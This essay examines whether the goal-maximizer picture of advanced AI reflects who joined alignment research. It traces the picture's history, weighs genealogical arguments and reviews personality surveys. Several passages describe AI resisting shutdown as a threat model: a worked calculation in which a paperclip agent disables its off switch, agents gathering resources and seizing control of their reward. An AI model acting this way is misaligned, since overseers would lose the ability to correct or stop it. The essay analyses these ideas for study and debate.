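# Does the goal-maximizer model of AI reflect who became an alignment researcher?

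## The goal-maximizer model and the claim that selection explains it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the research field that works on that problem. Much of the field's early writing pictured advanced AI as an agent with one stable set of goals that picks whatever action best serves them. Much of the case that advanced AI would be dangerous depends on this picture, called the goal-maximizer model. Some critics think the model prevailed because a certain kind of person entered alignment research and stayed, and that its success had little to do with machines themselves. Defenders reply that the model follows from theorems about rational choice and from the way developers train capable AI.

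### What the maximizer model claims

The standard illustration is a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, an example associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such a machine would acquire steel, improve itself and, according to Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips*, resist any attempt to divert it. It would act not out of hostility but because steel and continued operation are useful for making clips.

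A small calculation shows why the machine would resist being switched off. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value to an agent, weighted by its probability. Let each clip be worth one unit to the machine. Suppose it will make 1,000 clips this week if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and there is a 30% chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 700. Disabling the switch takes time in which the machine would have made 100 clips, but it is then certain to make the other 900, so the expected utility is 900. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore disables the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

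Whether the machine leaves its switch alone depends on what it values. If it also places a value of 300 units on having left its controls alone, then leaving the switch alone scores 1,000 and tampering with it scores 900. The machine is coherent with or without this second value, meaning that its preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A coherence theorem is a result that is said to show that an agent that isn't coherent will, in some situations, make choices that are worse by its own preferences. So coherence alone does not make a machine fight its operators.

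The model also requires the agent to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently acts to bring about certain future outcomes and finds new means when the old ones are blocked. A machine that prefers to press the left-hand button regardless of the outcome is coherent but has no goal in this sense.

Instrumental convergence is the claim, proposed by Bostrom (2012) in *The superintelligent will*, that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as resources and self-preservation. If that is right, a machine built to cure cancer has much the same reason to avoid being switched off as one built to make paperclips. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory, assuming that an agent's desires are picked at random, and found support for part of it. Such an agent leans toward preserving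 its own desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and toward choices that leave less up to chance.

Many readers take the paperclip example to be about an AI that somebody told to make paperclips, so that the mistake lay in the instruction. The Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most influential writers, instead meant that people gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human. Critics reject the assumption, common to both readings, that the machine ends up with a single stable goal and pursues it by every available means.

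Three groups dispute the goal-maximizer model. Shard theorists hold that training produces many separate learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in some contexts. Proponents of the simulator view hold that a language model imitates many possible characters and has no single goal of its own. Machine-learning empiricists hold that evidence from trained systems should outweigh abstract argument about future ones. Others reply to all three with the coherence defence, arguing that an agent that departs from expected-utility maximization loses things it wants, so increasingly capable agents will look more and more like maximizers.

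Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, describes a culture clash. One side points out that humans and language models plainly do not behave like ruthless planners, and accuses the other of theorizing without regard for reality. The other side replies that its critics assume the future will resemble the present. Byrnes belongs to the second group but concedes that it needs to explain why human brains do not fit its models.

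### Four routes from people to picture

The self-selection hypothesis is that the maximizer model prevailed more because of who entered and stayed in the field than because of evidence. Its proponents often conflate four mechanisms that would have different observable effects.

The simplest form of selection is at entry, where people who enjoy abstract argument about ideal agents are the ones who join the field. If this happened, newcomers should enjoy this kind of argument more than comparable people, such as students in other branches of computer science, before they have read anything about alignment. People of the same temperament who never join should also find the maximizer model appealing when somebody explains it to them.

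The argument filter does not depend on people having an unusual temperament. All sorts of people hear the case, those who find it unconvincing leave, and those who remain agree. A cohort followed from its first contact with the arguments would grow more uniform in its views as people dropped out, even if nobody changed their mind. A survey of working researchers would not show this, because it reaches only the people who stayed.

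Projection means modelling another mind on one's own mind, or on one's own ideal of thinking. If researchers are projecting, each one's picture of AI should match how that person reasons, or wishes they reasoned, even among colleagues who have read the same papers. Critics would project too, so someone who experiences their own motives as a loose bundle of habits should find shard theory natural. Projection is also the only one of these mechanisms that explains the model's content, since the others could have spread almost any picture of AI.

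An obvious difficulty with this claim is that the paperclip story was supposed to teach people *not* to project, since its point was that AIs need not have human-like motives. Byrnes also argues that the maximizer is alien to most people. On this account, human brains contain an "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others think well of them, or when they merely imagine it. Someone saving for a car feels proud of the plan from the first week, and that pride, more than the distant car, keeps them saving. Maximizers have no such reward, so a researcher who simply projected an ordinary human mind onto a machine would imagine something much gentler.

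The remaining version of the claim is that alignment researchers project an ideal onto AI. Byrnes allows that unusually "agentic" people come somewhat closer to the maximizer, and mentions taking a highly paid job to give the money away. Most outsiders assume that anyone who claims to do this is lying, but effective altruism, a movement with close ties to alignment research, admires it. People who admire acting for distant consequences might well expect a superior mind to always do so.

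Institutional reinforcement acts on people after they join the field. Senior researchers set the agenda, funders pay for work that fits it, and introductory courses teach the model to newcomers. If this explains the model's popularity, individuals should move toward it after they join, and views should cluster by supervisor, course and funder. Medicine provides an example of clustering by funder. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Funders may produce such a gap by influencing conclusions, or by choosing people and projects that were already heading toward them. To distinguish reinforcement from entry in alignment research, one would need to know what people believed before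 they had funding and mentors.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

Even if all four mechanisms are real, they don't show that the maximizer model is false. Logic textbooks call the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from the genetic fallacy. Their stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who concluded that the benzene molecule is a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is no reason to reject his conclusion, which he later confirmed by experiment.

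Justin McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, thinks the textbooks go too far. If 90% of the marbles in an urn are white, learning that a marble came from that urn is a good reason to think it is white, even if you haven't seen it. Likewise, learning that a belief came from a reliable or an unreliable source is a reason to think it true or false. On McBrayer's account, a belief's history matters if it includes the evidence for the belief. Suppose you believe your tank is full because the gauge reads full. If a friend finds that the wire to the gauge has been cut, you lose your reason for thinking the tank is full, but you gain no reason to think it is empty. If the friend finds instead that the factory fitted the float upside down, so that "full" means empty, you lose your original reason and gain a reason to think the tank is empty.

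Asking why a person accepts the maximizer model settles much of the dispute over whether selection undermines it. A researcher who has worked through a proof and checked that its assumptions fit real systems has the proof as evidence, and a claim about researchers' temperaments doesn't weaken it. Someone who accepts the model because every well-informed person they know does is relying on that agreement, which wouldn't indicate whether the model is correct if the self-selection hypothesis is true. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They have followed an argument and found it compelling, but selection could also make their sense of what is compelling unreliable.

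Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, reached a similar position from inside the field. Yudkowsky wrote that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them. But Yudkowsky also argued that an idea's origins deserve attention until the evidence is clear-cut, as it now is for the structure of benzene. People who have absorbed an idea find support for it everywhere and give it up less readily than they suppose. Claims about AI systems that nobody has built yet do not have evidence that clear, so by Yudkowsky's standard the origins of the maximizer model are a fair subject.

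Philosophers have studied the same problem as one of irrelevant influences, meaning factors that shaped a belief without bearing on its truth. Their usual example is G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of that generation trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. In the 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…*, Roger White argued that whatever is troubling here comes from something more familiar, such as the fact that able people at Harvard disagree, which would be worrying however Cohen had formed the belief.

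Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) argues that disagreement is one sign of error and a suspicious influence is another, and that a suspicious influence can be present without disagreement, as when everybody shares the same bias. This matters for alignment because a filter that perfectly selected people who accept the argument would leave no dissenters in the field whose disagreement could signal an error.

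In Vavova's main example, you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, but they won't say which half you were in. The probability that you are in error is now about one half, and you can't dismiss the worry by arguing that pet therapy does work and that you therefore weren't primed. The experimenter can dismiss it, because error is merely possible for someone with no particular reason to suspect having been primed.

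Vavova concludes from this that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments that led you to it. A stricter rule would require you to give up any belief whose reliability you cannot independently establish. White saw that this rule leads to general scepticism, and Vavova avoids this scepticism by requiring positive evidence of error.

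In alignment, the principle applies to both defenders and critics of the maximizer model. Saying "You only believe that because you are the type who likes decision theory" raises a possibility but doesn't give a reason to revise the belief. It would give one if, say, people of that type turned out to accept the model just as readily from a flawed argument as from a sound one. Defenders cannot use the model's truth as evidence that the field was lucky enough to attract people who see clearly, because its truth is what is in dispute. They can argue that mathematical training makes people better judges of theorems, since that does not presuppose the model. Critics who have spent their careers on present-day systems have been through a different kind of selection, and their views face the same test.

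Seyed Mohammad Yarandi, in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor behind a belief justifies some unease and gives a reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Alignment researchers are in roughly this position, because the story about their temperament is plausible but unmeasured.

### What agreement among researchers is worth

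Outsiders who cannot check the theorems for themselves will want to know how much weight to put on the fact that many researchers accept the model. Goldman gives the tool, a ratio of two probabilities:

P(the researcher agrees, if the model is true) ÷ P(the researcher agrees, if the model is false)

Agreement is evidence for the model only to the extent that it is more likely if the model is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and multiplying the model's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds.

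In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts out 50% confident in the model. Researcher A, who has studied the arguments, accepts it. If people like A accept the model 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the outsider moves to 80%. Then B, a student of A's, accepts it too. If B would agree with A 90% of the time whether or not the model is true, the likelihood ratio for B's agreement, given A's, is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the outsider stays at 80%. Goldman calls someone like B a non-discriminating reflector, and even a thousand of them would not change the outsider's confidence. If B had worked through the question independently and as reliably as A, the odds would have risen to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

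B represents institutional reinforcement. Entry and projection lower the ratio earlier, when A forms a view. Suppose A has the sort of mind that finds the maximizer model natural, and would accept it 90% of the time if it were true and 75% of the time if it were false. The ratio drops to 1.2, and A's agreement raises the outsider's confidence in the model from 50% to only 55%. The argument filter has a similar effect when the outsider asks only people who stayed, because this misses the informative disagreement of those who left.

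The outsider ends up at 50% or higher in all of these cases. Selection can make researchers' agreement worthless as evidence, which brings the ratio down to 1, but it cannot by itself make their agreement evidence against the model. Agreement would count against the model only if researchers were more likely to accept it when it is false than when it is true, and the self-selection hypothesis does not claim this.

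Dissent from researchers of A's type is stronger evidence than their agreement. If they accept the model 90% of the time when it is true and 75% of the time when it is false, they reject it 10% and 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a rejection is therefore 0.4, so if one of them studies the arguments carefully and rejects the model, an outsider's confidence in it should fall from 50% to 29%. The more a field favors agreement, the more an outsider should want to hear from insiders who disagree, provided they reached their doubts independently.

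## Historical documents: where the model came from

Most of the maximizer model is older than alignment research. Its parts came from economics, statistics and mainstream computer science, and the people who assembled them mostly named their sources. Documents can show where an idea came from, when it appeared and what reasons its proponents gave, but not why readers found those reasons persuasive. They still limit what the self-selection hypothesis can explain, because the temperament of people who joined the field after 2000 couldn't have influenced what economists wrote in 1944.

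### From gambles to machines

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the core of the model in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944; proof added in the 1947 edition). They proved that a person's preferences between gambles are coherent if they obey a few axioms. Their gambles had known odds, like those of a roulette wheel. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended the result to people who have to judge the odds for themselves. Both books were about human decisions, and neither discussed intelligent machines.

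Computer scientists later applied the idea to machines. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the standard textbook and organized the subject around the rational agent. Such an agent picks whatever action it can expect to maximize a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. This measure is a standard for judging the machine from outside. The textbook gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. A machine that follows this rule can be rational in Russell and Norvig's sense without containing a goal or doing any planning. The maximizer model instead puts the measure inside the machine, as something the machine pursues. Russell and Norvig also describe designs of that kind, as one type of agent among several.

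From 2000 onwards the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that would do well in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI considers every program that could have produced all its observations so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. It then scores each possible plan:

score of a plan = sum, over all those programs, of 2^(−length of the program in bits) × the total reward the program predicts for the plan

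A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, discards the programs that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats the calculation. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. But anyone who asked in 2005 what a perfect general intelligence would look like could find a complete mathematical description of one as a maximizer.

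### What alignment writers added

Russell and Norvig's agent and AIXI described ideal behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned that ideal into a prediction. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems that improve themselves will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's economics. "The Basic AI Drives" followed in 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) summarises the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit preferences like these, so markets and natural selection tend to eliminate them, but only where somebody is already exploiting them. Omohundro added that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would also repair weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, provided the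 repair did not take too many resources. In the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics. It would write its goals down explicitly, protect them from change, resist being switched off and gather resources.

Two steps in this argument don't come from economics. The first is goal-directedness, which the talk assumes when it opens by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The theorem only adds consistency to goals the system already has. The second is the claim that AIs will make themselves rational. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique from within the community, objects that the theorem describes what happens to agents that aren't maximizers and doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments of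 Omohundro and Bostrom compelling but "primarily philosophical", and tried to supply the missing mathematics. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, so at least some insiders saw the gap.

Yudkowsky's essays, most of which appeared between 2006 and 2009, adopted expected utility and Bayesian probability. They added the claim that human values are so intricate that a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong version of them would produce a worthless future. They also taught readers to use the same mathematics to guide their own thinking. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales credits Omohundro's two papers and a 2019 piece by Yudkowsky with inspiring the argument that advanced AIs will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

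In 2012 Bostrom adopted Omohundro's drives but renamed them, because "drive" suggests a psychological urge, and people pursue goals such as filing a tax return without having one. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, but in the same paper Bostrom also addressed which are likely, claiming that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Without some claim about which minds are likely, the paperclip maximizer is just one of very many possible minds.

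The fullest statement came two years later in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every possible world, updates those probabilities as it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody could build this agent, because it would have to consider too many possibilities. A single monitor with 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects the observable universe ever to perform. Bostrom therefore suggests viewing AI as a search for shortcuts that approximate the ideal. On this view, neural networks, decision trees and genetic algorithms are all ways to approximate the maximizer with less computation. *Book Review* (2019) describes *Superintelligence* as a readable overview of what everyone in the field was thinking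 up to 2014.

### The rival pictures

Alignment writers had other models of intelligence to choose from. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, had argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers can't compute the best option and instead "satisfice", taking the first one that is good enough. For example, a house seller with limited time accepts the first offer above some price. Omohundro later treated such limits as a stage that passes as computation becomes more plentiful. When computation is scarce, the best design is a fixed reaction. With more computation, the best design learns, then deliberates, and finally carries out the full calculation. Bostrom objected instead that a machine whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it will keep making more to be safe. This objection applies to a machine that maximizes its chance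 of reaching a modest goal. A machine that also accepted a good-enough *probability* of success would avoid the problem, unless the first adequate plan it found happened to be a drastic one.

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described a mind as many simple processes, none of them intelligent and none in charge. Omohundro acknowledged that agents made of many parts often behave irrationally because the parts conflict, but he treated this as a fault that self-improvement would repair. His view assumes that some part of the system has both a reason to repair the whole and the power to do it. Minsky's society may have no such part, and a process that benefits from the existing arrangement might block the repair.

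In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that had no central goal or model of the world. Layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, ran side by side, and one robot collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Omohundro's account of how designs change with computing power would place these robots at an early stage, well suited to simple tasks. Brooks had hoped that adding layers would eventually lead to much higher intelligence. This didn't happen, and no one reached general AI by writing down a utility function either.

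The next challenge came in 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later became a funder of the field. He criticized MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, whose main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool only reports the best action it calculates, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose to build the tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be far safer than a very intelligent agent.

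Yudkowsky replied that "report it" hides most of the difficulty. Suppose a patient asks such a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system scores its answers by how accurate they turn out to be and how little they cost. It might answer that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient then despairs and commits suicide, the answer was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also said that John McCarthy, Minsky and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had not thought of tool AI as the obvious solution either. If he was right about them, the idea's absence from early alignment research is weak evidence about the kind of person who did that research, since people well outside it had missed the idea too.

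*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, is a longer reply based on competition. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so firms will want to remove the supervisor. An agent can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think about each problem, so it should become more intelligent than a tool. Branwen had considered the idea that a pure predictor might plan like an agent mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, imitated agents convincingly. The argument doesn't depend on theorems about rational choice, and it is a good argument that companies will build AI that acts. But an AI can act without having one stable goal that governs everything it does.

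As an alternative to the goal-maximizer model, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a large collection of AI services with bounded tasks, including some that develop other services. Drexler observes that the usual picture borrows an abstraction "initially developed as an idealized model of human decision makers", which accurately describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's work. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services would be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. Drexler worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the report. So the field's leading institutions did not shut out people who rejected the model, although they may have given them less attention.

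### Was the model a relic of its time?

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that much of the concern about AI risk came from a time when people could hardly imagine a general intelligence that wasn't a utility maximizer. Its writer had absorbed the case for AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays and from living with alignment researchers, and read *Superintelligence* only later.

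The post's main evidence is a passage in which Bostrom imagines programmers handing their work to an AI. The programmer supplies a formal criterion of success, and the AI searches until it finds a solution that meets the criterion. Bostrom saw two dangers. The AI might settle on the first solution that met the criterion even if nobody wanted it, such as a planet full of paperclips, or it might do damage while searching, for instance by removing anything that could interfere. By 2024 programmers were describing what they wanted in ordinary English to models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models usually understood what they meant. The post calls the formal criterion a clear relic of a culture in which explicit maximizers were the easiest kind of advanced AI to imagine.

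Bostrom was clearly wrong about how people would give instructions to an AI programmer. He may not have been wrong about where a formal criterion of success would matter, because developers now train coding models by reinforcement learning on whether their programs pass automated tests. The company supplies this criterion during training, instead of the user supplying it afterwards.

The early writers also considered other designs. Omohundro listed neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, and said that the same pressures would act on all of them. Bostrom devoted several pages to neural networks and praised their ability to learn from experience. But neither had an example of a machine with broad abilities that didn't look like an agent pursuing a goal. Bostrom describes an earlier mistake of this kind. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that building a successful chess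 machine would mean understanding the core of human intellect, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough.

If the relic explanation is correct, it weakens the self-selection hypothesis as an explanation of where the model came from. Everyone who wrote about general AI in 2005 had the same few examples to work from, whatever their temperament, so a different group of people might well have reached the same picture. The post's personal testimony is better evidence for reinforcement. The writer had kept estimating a high chance of catastrophe partly from fear of embarrassment and of losing status among rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's essays. Lowering the estimate felt a little like leaving a religion, although the writer mostly didn't lose status. This is one person's account, and the writer admits that wishful thinking and contrarianism may also have influenced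 the new view.

One commenter replied that the case for catastrophe was always about systems that can reshape the world on their own initiative, as humans can, but better, and not about today's models. AI companies are trying to build such systems, the commenter argued, and current language models are by-products of that effort. Their harmlessness shows only that the companies haven't succeeded yet, just as the harmlessness of a computer-controlled opponent in a shooting game shows nothing about general intelligence.

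The reply is right that the good behaviour of present systems does not necessarily refute a claim about future ones. But defenders who say that well-behaved models are no evidence against the maximizer model must also accept that models that scheme or resist shutdown are no evidence for it. Another commenter suggested a middle position, that because nobody is certain the theoretical arguments are sound, the coherence of today's fairly capable systems is some evidence about how coherent more capable ones will have to be. The post reads much of *Superintelligence* as describing an AI that has a fixed utility function from the moment it is switched on, but a third commenter pointed out that an AI can be roughly describable as a maximizer without this.

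Later writing by the model's defenders no longer describes the AI as literal-minded. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the scenario in which an AI carries out a task without realizing that people wanted something else. A sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, and the worry is that it wouldn't care. This version of the model doesn't need the programmer's formal criterion, but the AI still pursues its own goals.

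### Companies, rationalists and projection

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known accusation of projection in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. He argued that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing one quantity and disregarding all the harm they do, and that executives who try to imagine a superintelligence are imagining their own firms.

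Chiang's account may well explain why the story appealed to Musk, but it fits the model's origins poorly. The paperclip example came from a philosopher at Oxford, and the mathematics came from a book published before Silicon Valley had any software companies. There is also a simpler explanation for the resemblance between companies and the AI in the model. Economists describe firms as profit maximizers, using the same theory of rational choice that Omohundro applied to AI, and Omohundro wrote that corporations with simple goals would show the same drives. If companies are close to being maximizers, a theory of what maximizers do should apply to them, so somebody who accepted the theory for good reasons would notice the likeness too.

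The ideal of making one's own preferences coherent is a more promising candidate for projection. It goes back at least to Savage. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices between gambles in which most people's natural answers violate Savage's axioms. Savage's own first answers violated them too, but after studying the conflict he changed one and described the change as correcting an error. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky used the same example to urge readers to revise their answers too, and showed how someone who kept the natural answers could end up paying a penny to have a switch thrown and another to have it thrown back.

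Omohundro's self-improving machine finds an inconsistency in its preferences and removes it, as Savage did with his own and as Yudkowsky recommended. In Yudkowsky's writing, the ideal of coherence appears alongside the prediction that AIs will become coherent, but the two would appear together whether or not anyone was projecting. Someone might expect AIs to become coherent because they admire coherence, or the argument about wasted resources might persuade them both to admire coherence and to expect it of AIs. Savage is a useful comparison because he held the ideal for himself without making any predictions about machines.

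### People who reached similar fears by other routes

The fear of advanced AI probably did not depend on one subculture's way of thinking, because several people outside that subculture arrived at the same fear. However, only one of the five best-known cases relied on the full maximizer model.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people build a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener's machine is goal-directed, but his argument does not use utility theory, which he disliked. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he had rejected the maximizer as a picture of humans, complaining that von Neumann's perfectly intelligent and perfectly ruthless player was a distortion of how people behave.

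By contrast, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, recommended maximizing expected utility as a rule for human decisions. Yet the 1965 argument that Bostrom quotes doesn't use that rule. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good didn't say what would make a machine disobedient.

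Russell, unlike the others, did rely on the maximizer. *Human Compatible* (2019) attributes the danger to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. Russell's remedy keeps the maximizer but makes it uncertain about what humans want, so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Russell came to this position from mainstream computer science, which counts against the idea that only a particular subculture could find the model convincing. But this isn't independent support for the model, because Russell co-wrote the textbook from which many alignment researchers learned it.

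Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both spent decades developing neural networks, became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023. Hinton has argued that an AI that can set its own subgoals will soon find that gaining more control helps with nearly everything else. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, requires the AI to have goals but not a perfectly coherent utility function. Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* also concerns goal-directed systems. He has since proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting, which is close to Karnofsky's tool. Bengio therefore treats goal pursuit as a design choice that developers can avoid, not an inevitable result of intelligence.

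Hinton and Bengio are the most informative cases about temperament, because they built their careers on an approach that researchers who preferred logic and explicit rules had long dismissed. Both had encountered the arguments years before they raised the alarm, and language models improved in between. They are also easy to pick out because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and has a similar background, knows the same arguments and rejects them.

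Wiener, Hinton and Bengio all assumed that a dangerous AI would pursue goals, and Good assumed only that it would be very capable. People with quite different intellectual tastes have found these assumptions reasonable. Of the five writers, only Russell built on anything close to the stronger claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a coherent maximizer. The selection of people into alignment research could therefore explain more of the support for that claim than for the weaker ones.

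### Traces of selection in the record

Some documents do show alignment organizations selecting for certain kinds of people. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky suggests that MIRI has two aims, to do useful work and to attract the right community, and Yudkowsky answers "I guess so." A year earlier, in the reply about tool AI, Yudkowsky had written that the work required a specialist who could read Hutter's equations for AIXI and see that the agent would try to seize control of its own reward. An organization that recruits this way will end up with people who find it natural to think with formal models of ideal agents.

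The 2013 recruitment could have helped keep the model dominant but couldn't have produced it, because Omohundro had published the main argument by 2008 and Bostrom's paper appeared in 2012. The hiring criterion, the ability to see what an equation implies, is also ambiguous, because someone would need the same ability to find a flaw in the argument.

There is less evidence of how audiences reacted. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea that a chess robot would avoid being switched off, while at some early lectures audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted. Omohundro had expected them to agree and start working on safe designs. An argument filter needs divided reactions like these, but lecture recordings don't show what the angry listeners did next or whether their objections were any good.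 People who heard the argument, disagreed and went back to their own work had little reason to write anything down.

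## Personality surveys: who works on alignment and whether temperament predicts views

Nobody measured the temperaments of the people who first read Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom and stayed in the field. The nearest substitute is to measure people who work on alignment today. If the field attracts a certain kind of mind, its members should differ in personality from comparable people, and the traits that distinguish them should correlate with belief in the maximizer model. Several surveys provide evidence on the first prediction, but there is very little on the second because the people who ran personality surveys didn't ask researchers how they picture advanced AI.

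### Who answered AE Studio's survey

The main source on alignment researchers is *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme. About 125 alignment researchers answered one survey, and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work answered the other. AE Studio found almost all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and it offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

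Another reader gave up partway through the survey and expected those who finished to be junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most respondents were therefore real researchers, but they may not have been typical. The survey recruited volunteers on LessWrong, the forum most closely associated with Yudkowsky's essays, so it missed researchers at AI companies who never visit the site. It may therefore exaggerate how closely alignment researchers resemble the community in which the maximizer model developed.

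The results also depend on who responded. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

### What the researchers were like

Respondents filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions). Alignment researchers scored above the general population on all except agreeableness, where they were about average. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

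The alignment researchers were also somewhat less agreeable and less conscientious than the effective altruists. AE Studio's test statistics imply that the gap in agreeableness is about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen effective altruist would score higher on agreeableness than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

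Alignment researchers and effective altruists gave similar answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Both groups cared little about tradition and a lot about compassion, but alignment researchers put more weight on individual liberty and effective altruists put more on compassion. None of these scales measures a taste for abstract argument about ideal agents, which is the trait people would have to be selected for when they enter the field. Openness comes closest, but it covers a love of art as well as a love of ideas. AE Studio suspected that alignment researchers score high on openness mainly because they love ideas, but left the question for later work.

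Men outnumbered women almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and about two to one among the effective altruists. Something clearly selects who does alignment research, although many engineering fields are also mostly male. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, added that in the winter of 2023–24 it had four men for every woman among its participants and twelve for every woman among its mentors. Applicants for the following summer included only 2.6 men per woman. Mentors could be more heavily male than newcomers because women leave the field at a higher rate or because the field has only recently begun to attract them. The argument filter is just as hard to detect with data from a single point in time.

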